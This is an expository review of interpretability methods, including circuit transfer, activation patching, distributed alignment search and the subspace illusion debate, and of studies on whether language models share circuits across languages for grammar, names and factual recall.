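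When one task's circuit works on the other task but not the reverse, there are at least two possible explanations, according to Rai and colleagues. One mechanism may include the other, or the two may be different mechanisms that partly overlap. Inclusion would be unsurprising in a matched task pair. For example, if number words need extra reading steps before a shared adder, the word circuit might work on digits while the digit circuit fails on words. Researchers can check for inclusion by measuring the fraction of the digit circuit (A) that is also in the word circuit (B), |A ∩ B| / |A|, which should be close to 1. However, a circuit that contains two separate mechanisms can also score well on both tasks, as Rai and colleagues' mixed arithmetic and box-question circuit did.

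The result is just as hard to interpret when each version's circuit fails on the other version. A circuit found on digits will probably fail on words if it lacks the components that process inputs like "forty-four", even if the model uses the same adder for both. Transferring whole circuits therefore cannot separate differences in input processing from differences in task computation.

Transfer scores also depend on which parts of the network the researcher leaves intact. When a circuit is defined as a set of connections, some evaluations keep only that set. Others keep all outgoing connections from any component that sends at least one connection in the set. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this looser rule raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The extra connections can make a circuit seem to transfer when the selected connections alone would not.

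A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one. To check their transfer test, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a token from the prompt, and after another it had to ignore the prompt and answer from memory. They confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules, and the transfer test then detected the difference. In their main experiment, the test could not reliably detect advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

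### Swapping part of a circuit

Nikankin and colleagues deal with the reading problem by dividing each circuit by position. Part D is at the text or picture that contains the data, part Q is at the question, and part G is at the last position, where the model generates the answer. To test Q, they replace it in the text circuit with the matching part of the picture circuit and measure faithfulness on text. They then do the reverse and average the two:

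swap score = ½ [*F*(D_text ∪ Q_picture ∪ G_text, text) + *F*(D_picture ∪ Q_text ∪ G_picture, picture)]

For comparison, they put in the same number of random components:

normalised swap score = (swap − random) / (original − random)

If the original circuits average 0.85, the swapped ones 0.79 and the random replacement 0.25, the normalised score is (0.79 − 0.25) / (0.85 − 0.25) = 0.90. This means the borrowed part recovers 90% of the score lost under random replacement. In the actual study, the question and answer parts were interchangeable between text and pictures, but the data parts were not.

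A swap changes which components the researcher leaves intact, but it moves no values between runs. When the picture circuit's question components replace those in the text circuit, they still process a text prompt. The result shows that they can do the job on text, but not that they produce the same values on text as on a picture.

The normalised score is unreliable when the part hardly matters, because the random replacement scores almost as well as the original and the denominator is close to zero. Averaging the two directions can hide a swap that works only one way, so it helps to report them separately. The method also needs a sensible way to divide the prompt. For a sum in digits and in words, the numbers and operation could form one part and the final "=" or "equals" another, but the model might do some of the adding in both parts.

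### Patching an activation from one form into the other

A researcher can test whether the two forms produce compatible values by copying a value from one to the other. For example, the researcher runs the model on "thirty-one minus seventeen equals" and saves the residual stream at the last position after some layer. The researcher then runs the model on "45 + 23 =" and replaces the vector at the same position and layer with the saved one. The last position is a natural choice because both prompts have one, whereas the earlier positions may not line up.

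The two problems have different numbers and different operations, so the output should depend on which kind of content the saved vector holds.

| Output after the patch | What the vector probably carried |
|---|---|
| 68 (unchanged) | Nothing the digit run could use at that point |
| 22 (45 − 23) | The operation |
| 48 (31 + 17) | The two numbers |
| 14 (31 − 17) | The answer, or the numbers and the operation together |
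| "fourteen" | The same, along with the form of the answer |
| "sixty-eight" | Only the form of the answer |
| Unrelated text | Unclear, since the patch may have damaged the run |

An unchanged answer is ambiguous. The vector may not carry the relevant information yet, other positions may supply the original information again, or the model may represent the same quantity differently in the two forms. Patching from 31 − 17 in digits, at the same layer, helps separate these explanations. If the patch from digits changes the answer and the patch from words does not, the model probably represents the quantity differently in the two forms at that point. If neither patch changes the answer, the experiment does not show whether the forms share a representation.

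A successful patch shows that the digit run can use a vector that came from words, which is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than a successful swap of components. Bayat Makou and colleagues exchanged internal values between copying prompts made of common and rare tokens, and found them interchangeable. But compatible values can come from different computations. If a model had one adder for digits and another for words, both could represent their answers in the same way, and a patch after the addition would still give 14. Patches at earlier layers, where the vector carries the operation but not yet the answer, give better evidence about the computation.

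### Distributed alignment search

A patch that replaces the whole residual stream vector may transfer the operation, the numbers and the form of the answer together. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which searches for a direction in the vector that carries one variable, so that the researcher can change that variable without changing the others.

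Let *b* be the vector from the run that receives the patch (the base), *s* the vector from the other run (the source), and *v* a direction of length 1. The patched vector is

*b*′ = *b* + (*s*·*v* − *b*·*v*) *v*

The dot product *s*·*v* measures how far *s* extends along *v*. The formula replaces the base's value along *v* with the source's and keeps everything perpendicular to *v* unchanged.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the need for directions with a tiny network that computes whether two inputs are both true. It has two hidden neurons, each of which mixes both inputs, and it outputs "true" if their values add up to more than 1.8. The hidden values are (−0.34, 0.94) for the inputs false and true, and (0.60, 1.28) for true and true.

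Suppose a researcher wants to change only the first input from false to true. Copying the first neuron's value gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the output is still "false". The network represents the first input separately, but along the direction *v* = (0.94, 0.34) rather than in a single neuron. Since *b*·*v* = 0 and *s*·*v* = 1, patching along *v* gives (−0.34, 0.94) + (0.94, 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28). This adds up to 1.88, and the output changes to "true".

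In a large model, nobody knows *v* in advance. DAS learns it in four steps.

1. The researcher states a hypothesis, such as "the model represents the operation separately from the numbers".
2. The researcher makes many base and source prompts and works out what the answer should be if the hypothesis is right. Moving subtraction into 45 + 23 should give 22.
3. Gradient descent adjusts *v* to make those answers more likely. The model's own weights do not change.
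4. The researcher tests *v* on new prompts and counts how often the model gives the predicted answer. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy, or interchange accuracy for short.

When a variable needs more than one direction, DAS learns a rotation of the whole vector and swaps several of the rotated coordinates. The researcher has to choose how many, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version called Boundless DAS that also learns the number. Perfect interchange accuracy means the hypothesis correctly predicts the model's behaviour under every swap tested. Testing all possible swaps is usually impractical, so researchers use a random sample, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes.

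For a matched task pair, the researcher learns the direction *v* on one form and uses it unchanged on the other. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) do this across languages in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. They might learn a direction from English pairs such as "the man" and "the men", where it should change "is" to "are", and then apply it to a base and a source that are both Italian sentences. They measure how much the source's verb form gains in probability relative to the base's form. In their statistical tests, they divide this by the direction's effect in the language it came from.

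### Controls for a learned direction

Gradient descent always returns some direction, even when the model doesn't use the variable. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for a carry in two versions of a model. On new problems, the swap produced the exact predicted answer only 1.6% of the time for one version and 12.5% for the other. The scores were also low on the problems used to choose the intervention (3.1% and 9.4%). Either the model did not store the carry this way in the places searched, or the method could not find it.

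A high score could come from memorisation of the training prompts, so the first check should use new words and sentence templates. The direction might also just raise the probability of particular words. Boguraev and colleagues test for this with wrong answers. The direction that switches "is" to "are" should not also switch "dog" to "run" after "the man" and "the men". They also try each direction on unrelated grammatical constructions, where it should have no effect, and on the original construction with new grammatical answers, where it should still work.

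Another control uses an untrained network. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on random networks that performed at chance when judging whether objects matched. DAS could not raise interchange accuracy above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because there was more random structure to search. A high score in a large model is therefore more convincing if the same search fails on a random model of the same size.

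A direction or set of directions may also encode something simpler than the researcher thought. Geiger and colleagues studied a language model that judged whether one sentence followed from another. DAS found a subspace that seemed to encode whether one word entailed another, as "taxi" entails "car", with an interchange accuracy of 100%. But when they searched within that subspace, they could separate the identities of the two words almost perfectly. The model had apparently stored both words without working out the relation between them. When they repeated this search in a trained network for the matching-objects task, accuracy at identifying an object stayed at chance, so that network did seem to represent the relation itself. In arithmetic, a subspace that seems to encode a sum could likewise encode only the two numbers being added.

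### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that patching along a learned direction can change the output as predicted even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

Their simplest example is a network that outputs its input, *x*. It has three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and calculates its output as 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Only the third value carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but affects nothing, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.

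Next, we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction halfway between the first two values. The source is (5, 0, 5), the base is (1, 0, 1), and the patched vector is (3, 2, 1). The output is 0 + 4 + 1 = 5 because the patch took part of the difference between the two inputs from the disconnected value and moved it into the dormant value. A patch that had found where the network stores its input would give the same output.

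Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They looked for a direction that carries the position of the repeated name in an MLP block that earlier work had found unimportant for the task. Patching along the learned direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 47%. The reduction fell to 14% when they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the block's output. Replacing the block's entire activity instead increased the preference by 8%. They also found such directions after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

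They ran the same checks on a direction in the residual stream, which all the information at a position has to pass through. Patching this direction reduced the preference by 141%, so the model usually switched to the wrong name. The reduction was 128% after removing the less relevant part of the direction, and 124% when patching the whole residual stream. They recommend using DAS in the residual stream and checking how the rest of the model writes to and reads from any direction DAS finds.

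In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They see nothing suspicious in a direction that has a disconnected part, because ordinary activations also vary in ways that later layers cannot read. They also argue that the test would reject the third hidden value in the toy network, which everyone accepts as the real one. They calculate that removing its disconnected part makes the patch from 5 into 1 give 1.8 instead of 5.

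That calculation leaves a direction shorter than length 1, but the patching formula requires length 1. After rescaling, the direction gives hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the test now accepts the third value. It also accepts the misleading direction, because the connected parts of the two directions are identical once rescaled. The toy network shows that the effect is possible, but not whether the test is reliable.

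Wu and colleagues' criticism of the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. The suspicious MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a null result, while the residual-stream direction changed it in 74.8%. They also point out that a model's preference can fall by half without changing its answer, for example if the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so an effect can matter even if it is too small to change the answer alone. In a further experiment, Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction will probably not work on other pairs.

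Both groups found the name's position in the residual stream, and both want separate test data. Successful transfer between matched tasks does not remove the problem. If the disconnected part of a direction varies with the operation in both the digit and word forms, the same dormant pathway could change the answer in both, so a researcher should repeat the checks on the second form.

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) raise the broader concern that many patches create vectors the model never produces itself. For example, if all natural vectors lie within a circle of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. This is harmless if later layers respond to the new vector as they would to a natural one, but it can activate neurons that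 are inactive on all real inputs.

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty during training that keeps patched vectors close to natural ones with the same values. In a small artificial network, this cut the average divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while interchange accuracy stayed above 99%. They also learned alignments on one group of classes and tested them on another. Alignments with more divergence transferred less well, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. This suggests that a direction may fail to transfer between two forms of a task because it was partly an artefact on the first. But the evidence comes from artificial data, and Grant and colleagues warn that the penalty is not guaranteed to remove hidden pathways.

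Sutter and others showed in 2025 that, under certain assumptions, a powerful enough non-linear mapping can match any algorithm to a network. A match found with a single direction is therefore better evidence than one found with a flexible mapping.

### Which claim each measure supports

| Measure | Claim that a good result supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap, above chance and relative to its ceiling | The two forms rely on many of the same components | What those components do in each form |
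| Correlation between importance maps, above that for unrelated tasks | The same components matter to a similar degree | What those components do in each form |
| Circuit transfer in both directions | Either circuit is enough for both forms | Whether each circuit contains one mechanism or two |
| Circuit transfer in one direction | One circuit is enough for both forms | Whether one mechanism includes the other or they only partly overlap |
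| Swapping part of a circuit | The two parts can do the same job at that stage | Whether they produce the same values |
| Patching an activation across forms | One form can use a value computed in the other | Which part of the value matters, and whether the earlier steps are the same |
| DAS direction learned on one form and tested on the other, with controls | The same direction can control one variable in both forms | Whether the model normally uses that direction, unless further tests rule out dormant pathways |

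## Does a model use the same circuit for the same task in two languages?

Translating a prompt changes nearly every token but keeps the problem the same, so it is an easy way to make matched task pairs. Results so far suggest that models partly share circuits across languages. When two languages need the same grammatical operation, models tend to use many of the same attention heads for both. Most of the language-specific processing that researchers have located happens late in the network.

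### The same names task in English and Chinese

In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) began with the indirect-object task, in which the model names the person being given something. The task is nearly identical in English and Chinese. They translated 15 templates and the names with ChatGPT and had native speakers check the results. Every name is a single token. The word order still differs somewhat, because the Chinese prompt puts the gift before the verb and ends in "gave".

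The multilingual model, BLOOM-560M, preferred the correct name to the repeated one on all of the English prompts and 95% of the Chinese ones. For 50 prompts in each language, the researchers measured how much each attention head contributed to the residual stream, using information flow routes, a method that needs no counterfactual. They counted a head as active on a prompt if its contribution passed a fixed threshold. Across all heads, the correlation between how often a head was active in English and in Chinese was 0.72.

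As a baseline, Zhang and colleagues compared the English names task with an English past-tense task and found a correlation of 0.48. The matched pair, which poses the same problem in two languages, had a higher correlation, so in this model the problem predicted which heads were active better than the language did. But 0.48 is fairly high for tasks that should have little in common. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of the shared heads are useful for many tasks. The two English tasks also both involve copying an earlier word, which may have raised the baseline.

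To find out what the heads do, they used path patching, a form of activation patching that works backwards from the output, first finding the heads that affect the answer directly and then the heads that affect those. In both English and Chinese, they found repetition detectors, steering heads and name-movers, the roles already known from GPT-2 small. Mostly the same heads filled each role in both languages.

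A model might use the same circuit in both languages because it learned the task in one and can reuse the circuit for the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared two separately trained models, GPT-2 small, which was trained on English, and CPM-distilled, a Chinese model with the same architecture. Head positions don't correspond between such models, so they compared the heads' roles and found all three roles in both.

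The two models differ in some of the heads that lower names' scores. GPT-2 has "negative" name-mover heads, which lower the scores of the names that the ordinary ones promote. CPM instead has a head that takes information directly from the repetition detectors and lowers the repeated name's score. CPM ranked the correct name first on only 57.5% of prompts, compared with 97.5% for GPT-2. Still, the comparison suggests that the task itself leads training towards this algorithm in either language. Testing whether the two languages also share components requires a multilingual model.

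### When one language needs an extra step

Zhang and colleagues' second task tests the past tense, which English marks on the verb and Chinese does not. After "Now I visit. Yesterday I also", the English answer is "visited". The Chinese verb keeps the same form, so the model only has to repeat it, which makes the Chinese version a doubtful counterpart. They used 62 regular verbs and switched from BLOOM to Qwen2-0.5B because BLOOM's top answer was correct for only 13% of the Chinese prompts. Qwen's was correct for 26% of the Chinese prompts and 58% of the English ones.

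They then removed three parts of the model by setting their outputs to zero. L19H4 means head 4 in layer 19, and "places" are positions in the model's ranking of possible next tokens.

| Part removed | Effect in English | Effect in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Past-tense heads (L19H4, L19H5) | Present-tense forms rise by 83 places on average | The correct verb rises by 5 places |
| Copy heads (L21H3, L21H4, L21H13) | Past-tense verbs fall by 142 places and present-tense verbs by 221 | Verbs fall by 202 places |
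| MLP blocks from layer 20 onwards | Correct top answers fall from 58% to 18% | Correct top answers stay at about 25% |

The copy heads, which promote the verb from the first sentence, matter in both languages. L19H4 promotes past-tense words in general, such as "was" and "were", and is often active on the English prompts but not on the Chinese ones. It seems to suppress the present-tense form, which becomes the second most likely answer when both past-tense heads are missing. The late MLP blocks appear to be mainly responsible for changing the verb's form. Removing them reduced how often the model chose the past form over the present form from 97% to 47%, which is about chance.

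The evidence for Chinese is weak. The model got only about 16 of the 62 verbs right, and about 15 without the MLP blocks. The search for past-tense heads also used only English prompts, since Chinese has no pair of verb forms to contrast, so it would not have found a head that does something comparable for Chinese. The experiment does show that the English answers depend on processing that the Chinese answers don't need.

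### Following one signal through English and Spanish

A model can use the same attention head in two languages without getting the same information from it. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, therefore traced what one head in Gemma 2B passes on when the model has to make a verb agree with its subject.

Their English prompts came from CausalGym. In a typical counterfactual pair, the subject changes from "executive" to "executives", so the next word should change from "has" to "have". For Spanish, they had GPT-4 suggest nouns and verbs, discarded those that take more than one token, and built similar sentences from the rest. Gemma suits this kind of study because its vocabulary of 256,000 tokens includes many whole words from languages other than English.

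They patched values between the singular and plural prompts within each language. The signal takes much the same route in both.

1. In the early layers, the information about number is at the position of the subject noun. Patching there changes the verb.
2. In layer 13, attention moves this information to the last position. The head with the largest effect there is L13H7.
3. L13H7 writes the number along a single direction in the residual stream, with singular and plural at opposite ends.
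4. In the MLP block of the same layer, neuron 2069 responds to what L13H7 wrote. With a plural subject its value is positive, which promotes "are" and "were". With a singular subject its value is negative, which promotes "is", "has" and "was".
5. MLP blocks in later layers strengthen the same preference.

A neuron in an ordinary MLP block could not do step 4 alone, because its value cannot fall far below zero. Gemma's MLP blocks calculate each neuron's value by multiplying two readings of the residual stream *x*:

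neuron value = *g*(*x* · *w*_gate) × (*x* · *w*_in)

Here *g* is the activation function, and the two *w*'s are the neuron's input weights. The second factor can be strongly negative, so a single neuron can push the verb toward either form.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà found the direction in step 3 with principal component analysis, which picks out the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. They ran it on L13H7's outputs for English sentences to get a direction *d* of length 1. Then they changed the same head's output on Spanish sentences:

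new output = old output ± α*d*

They chose the strength α on separate validation examples. Adding the English direction to Spanish sentences with singular subjects made the plural verb more likely than the singular, and subtracting it from sentences with plural subjects had the opposite effect. In one example, the ten most likely next words originally included "era", "es" and "fue" ("was", "is" and "was"). After the change they included "son" and "eran" ("are" and "were"), while common words such as "de" and "en" stayed on the list. If the change had simply damaged the model, it would probably have disrupted the rest of the list too.

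The signal that the researchers found using only English therefore also affects Spanish verbs. Boguraev and colleagues have since tested learned directions across 15 languages.

The two circuits differ mainly in the later MLP blocks. The block in layer 17 contributes much more in Spanish than in English. One of its neurons activates only for plural subjects and promotes plural verbs in several languages other than English, such as Italian "abbiano", Spanish "continúan" and French "ont". As with the past tense, processing becomes more language-specific near the output.

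The same pattern appeared in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B, with a different head in the role of L13H7. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction weakened the Spanish preference for both singular and plural subjects but reversed it only for plural ones. Ferrando and Costa-jussà caution that all three models belong to one family and that more distant languages might behave differently. Both English and Spanish mark number on the verb, so this pair cannot show what happens when one language has no agreement.

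### From two languages to 29

In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) asked when languages share a circuit. Answering this requires languages with a range of grammars, and they began with 34. They took verb forms for 33 languages from UniMorph, a database of inflected words, and used a separate list of verbs for Chinese.

Each prompt follows a translated version of this template:

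Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense: [pronoun] [verb form]

The counterfactual changes the pronoun, for example from "I" to "he". They tested four contrasts in both directions: I/you (singular), I/he, he/they and we/they.

Three filters reduced the data.

- **Tokens.** The two verb forms may differ only in their last token. Spanish "meto" and "metes" ("I put" and "you put") pass, because one model splits them into "met" + "o" and "met" + "es". "Conozco" and "conoces" ("I know" and "you know") fail, because they already differ before the last token.
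- **Correct answers.** The model has to produce the right form.
- **Quantity.** At least 50 prompts have to remain for a language in a given model.

This left 29 languages across six models from five families: BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. In the tested contrasts, the verb changes with the subject in 24 of the languages but not in Chinese, Danish, Norwegian or Swedish. English is in between, since only "he speaks" differs from the other forms.

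### Two ways to score a head

Gidi and colleagues patched one attention head at a time, moving its output from the clean run into the corrupted run. They scored the result in two ways. The first, minimal-pair recovery, is essentially the recovery score from the names task. Its logit difference, Δ, is the score of the clean prompt's verb ending minus the score of the corrupted prompt's ending. The second uses only the score of the clean prompt's ending:

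target-logit recovery = score in the patched run − score in the corrupted run

Suppose the clean Spanish prompt has "tú" and needs "-es", while the corrupted prompt has "yo" and needs "-o". The following scores are invented.

| Run | Score of "-es" | Score of "-o" | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Corrupted | 8 | 11 | −3 |
| Patched | 9 | 10 | −1 |

Minimal-pair recovery is (Δ patched − Δ corrupted) / (Δ clean − Δ corrupted) = (−1 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.25, and target-logit recovery is 9 − 8 = 1.

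In Swedish, "I speak" and "you speak" both use "talar". The two endings are the same token, so Δ is 0 in every run and minimal-pair recovery becomes 0/0. Target-logit recovery can still be computed. If the score of "talar" is 12 after the clean pronoun, 11.6 after the corrupted one and 11.7 after patching, then patching restores 0.1 of the 0.4 points lost. This metric can therefore be used to compare Spanish and Swedish, but it is also positive for heads that raise the scores of both Spanish endings equally.

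For each language, the scores form a map of which heads matter. Gidi and colleagues correlated the absolute values of these maps between languages, comparing only maps from the same model, contrast and patching direction.

### Sharing depends on the grammatical operation

Among the languages with agreement, the correlation under minimal-pair recovery averaged 0.59, with averages from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on the contrast and direction. Individual comparisons varied widely (standard deviation 0.32), so some pairs of languages have very similar maps and others have little in common.

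Under target-logit recovery, languages with agreement were less similar to one another and the results varied more. In every model family, though, they were still much more similar to each other than to languages without agreement. Languages without agreement did not resemble one another much either. Ancestry is unlikely to explain the divide, since Danish, Norwegian and Swedish lack agreement but are close relatives of Icelandic and German, which have it.

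English gives the most useful comparison because its verb changes between some subjects (I/he and he/they) but not others (I/you and we/they). In all six models, the English map was closer to those of the languages with agreement when the English verb changes than when it stays the same. The model, vocabulary and amount of English training data are the same in both cases, so none of these can explain the difference.

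The contrasts where English inflects are also no more widely shared in general than the others. The minimal-pair results that Gidi and colleagues report for the other languages average 0.59 for both pairs of contrasts.

Noise could explain part of the result. When the verb has the same form for every pronoun, changing the pronoun may barely affect the verb's score, which leaves little for patching to recover. A map of very small effects will be mostly noise, so it will correlate poorly with any other map. Languages without agreement could therefore look different from all the others, and from each other, even if no separate mechanism exists. Comparing two maps made from separate sets of Swedish prompts would show how much of the low similarity comes from noise.

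The attention patterns give some further evidence. Gidi and colleagues measured where the 20 highest-scoring heads for each case attend when the model is about to produce the verb's last token.

| Languages and metric | Attention to the pronoun | Attention to other tokens, excluding the infinitive |
|---|---|---|
| With agreement, minimal-pair | 0.288 | 0.689 |
| With agreement, target-logit | 0.291 | 0.685 |
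| Without agreement, target-logit | 0.177 | 0.762 |

Heads that help a verb agree should attend to the subject, and the heads from languages with agreement do so more than those from languages without it. When the same head was in the top 20 for two languages, its attention patterns in the two had an average similarity of 0.93. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because each pattern has only three numbers, the largest of which is usually attention to other tokens. Even the average patterns for languages with and without agreement, which Gidi and colleagues treat as clearly different, have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

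Sharing also seems to develop during training. In a smaller BLOOM model, similarity between languages tended to rise between training steps 1,000 and 300,000. Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, made little consistent difference.

The earlier studies showed that two languages can share a circuit. The larger study suggests that sharing depends more on the grammatical operation than on the language. English and Chinese share heads for the names task even though they are unrelated, and how closely English's circuit resembles those of other languages depends on whether the English verb has to change.

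This conclusion has several limits. The prompts look like entries in a grammar book, and a model may complete those differently from ordinary sentences. Gidi and colleagues patched only attention heads, whereas the earlier studies found much of the language-specific processing in MLP blocks, so the similarity of 0.59 may leave out the part of the network where languages differ most. The researchers also kept only correct answers, so the results do not show what happens when a model gets agreement wrong. Of the 24 languages with agreement, 20 are Indo-European, and the other four are Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian and Turkish.

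### Agreement units across languages

Measuring smaller parts of the network shows less overlap between languages. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) measured individual coordinates of the residual stream, which they call units. For each kind of grammatical error, they compared activity on correct and incorrect sentences and kept the 1% of units whose activity differed most. In the Gemma model they used for several languages, this is about 870 units.

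The percentages here are the share of one set of units that also appears in the other, which gives higher numbers than overlap as defined earlier. The share expected by chance is 1%. Sets found from two halves of the English data for the same kind of error shared 83% of their units on average. English and Russian shared 10% of their agreement units, and English and Chinese shared 2%.

The low Chinese figure is hard to interpret. Chinese verbs do not agree with their subjects, so the Chinese tests covered pronouns and classifiers, the words that Chinese puts between a number and a noun. The figure may be low because the tests compared different grammatical operations.

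A further test used subject-verb agreement in 90 languages. The overlap between two languages' circuits ranged from none, for example between Tamil and Breton, to 72% between Serbo-Croatian and Czech. In a subset of 57 languages, circuits overlapped more when the languages had more similar syntax. This fits the finding that sharing follows grammar, but languages with similar syntax are often related and may also have similar words and spelling. The English comparison in Gidi and colleagues' study better separates grammar from these other factors.

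Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe their analysis as mainly correlational. They showed that removing English agreement units reduces accuracy on English sentences, but it would take further interventions to show how much the units shared across languages contribute.

### Recalling facts in different languages

Factual prompts make good matched task pairs because the answer refers to the same thing in every language. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The capital of France is" in English and ten other languages. They took the vector at the last position of an English prompt and patched it into a prompt in another language, layer by layer.

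One experiment used two prompts for the same kind of fact about different subjects. For example, a vector from "The capital of France is" might be inserted into the Spanish for "The capital of Greece is". At some layers, the typical answer would be "Athens" rather than "Atenas" or "Paris". At those layers, the vector already carries the language of the answer, but the model still takes the country from the Spanish prompt.

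In another experiment, the two prompts asked for different facts about the same subject. For example, a vector from "The capital of France is" might be inserted while the model processed the Spanish for "The official language of France is". When the vector was inserted at somewhat earlier layers, two of the three models often gave answers like "París", which answers the English prompt's question in Spanish. In these models, the question therefore reaches the last position before the output language does. In the third, an encoder-decoder model called mT5, both arrive at about the same layer.

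These patches work because the model can apply a question from an English prompt to a country from a Spanish prompt. Fierro and colleagues conclude that the models represent the subject and the question largely independently of language, but extract the answer in a language-specific way. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) adds weaker evidence from four larger models, where facts about cities appear in similar layers across languages.

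Fierro and colleagues also kept only correct answers, which left 2,332 facts in English for one model but only 42 in Japanese. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also examined wrong answers in *Paths Not Taken*. They gave Llama-3.2-3B parallel facts in six languages and used the logit lens, which converts the vector at each layer into token scores. When the model answered correctly, the English answer usually ranked first around layer 21, and the answer in the prompt's language overtook it in the last layers.

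The model was correct only 21.3% of the time. In 21.7% of the failures, it reached the right English answer but did not convert it into the other language. In the remaining 78.3%, the right English answer never ranked first. When Lu and colleagues asked the model to translate the English answers directly, it got 56.1% right, so it can often translate words it fails to convert during recall.

Both kinds of translation rely on the MLP blocks in layers 22 to 27, but the neurons' activity had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5 between the two tasks. Adding the average difference in activations between the tasks to the residual stream at layer 21 raised successful conversions from 40% to 68%. This suggests that a model can have a suitable mechanism but not use it fully when the same problem is given in another language.

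Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Language Gap*, describe a different kind of failure in Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that need two facts. When asked in English for the capital of the actress Anna Faris's country of citizenship, the model identified the United States and answered Washington. When asked in Italian, it identified Canada and answered Toronto. The same attention head was involved both times, but it attended to information about America in English and about Canada in Italian. When the researchers strengthened the neurons for America and suppressed those for Canada, the Italian answer changed to Washington.

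Sun and colleagues argue that the model stores facts in a form that does not depend on language but often fails to retrieve them. To test a remedy, they retrained only the 40 most important heads on 2,000 Japanese examples. Accuracy rose from 10% to 20% in Japanese and from 15% to 19% on average across eight languages. The gains in other languages support the idea that languages share these heads. But the model still got most questions wrong, even in English, so poor routing through these heads may explain only part of the failures.

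## Can a representation found in one language control the model in another?

The Anna Faris example showed that two languages can share an attention head that carries different content in each. Comparing the locations of the two circuits would not reveal this difference. A stronger test is to take a value or direction from one language, insert it into a run in another, and check whether the output changes as predicted. The English number direction that switched Spanish verbs passed such a test. Other researchers have since tried it on word meanings, more grammatical constructions and many more languages.

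### Moving a concept without its language

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model represents a word's meaning separately from the language it must answer in. They had Llama 2 7B translate single words. A typical source prompt gave five German words with their Italian translations, then the German word for "book". The target prompt did the same from French to Chinese, ending with the French word for "lemon". Because the prompts differ in both concept and output language, the answer after patching shows which of the two was transferred from the source prompt.

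For each of 200 pairs of prompts, the residual stream vector at the last token position was copied from the source run into the target run, one layer at a time.

| Most likely answer after the patch | What the copied vector supplied | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| "Lemon" in Chinese | Neither the concept nor the language | 0–11 |
| "Lemon" in Italian ("limone") | The output language only | 12–16 |
| "Book" in Italian ("libro") | Both | 17–31 |
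| "Book" in Chinese | The concept only | None |

The output language reaches the last position a few layers before the concept does. At the layers in between, the patched model answers in Italian but still translates the word in the French prompt. Fierro and colleagues found the reverse order for factual recall in two of their models. The output language may come first here because every example in a translation prompt shows it.

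To transfer only the concept, Dumas and colleagues patched a different position, replacing the vectors at the end of the French word for "lemon" with those from the German word for "book" at a chosen layer and all later ones. The rest of the prompt still indicated Chinese as the output language. The model gave the Chinese word for "book" a high probability when the patch started at any layer up to 15. Patches that started later had little effect, because by then the prompt's last position no longer received information from the patched word.

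This result still has two explanations. The model might represent "book" independently of language and then express it in Chinese. Or it might represent the German word specifically and have a separate route for translating German into Chinese. Dumas and colleagues distinguished these by averaging. Suppose the vector for a concept in language *i* is the sum of a concept part *c* and a language part *lᵢ*. The average over five languages is then

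*c* + (*l*₁ + *l*₂ + *l*₃ + *l*₄ + *l*₅) / 5

Averaging preserves the concept part and blurs only the language part. If concept and language were inseparable, the average would mix five different representations, and none of the model's ways of translating between languages would work on it.

Averaging vectors for the same concept from five language pairs, such as German to Italian and Russian to Korean, raised the probability of the right Chinese word. The probability did not rise when the average came from several prompts in the same language pair, so the gain came from mixing languages. Five other models showed the same improvement. The models could also write a dictionary definition from an averaged vector about as well as from the word itself.

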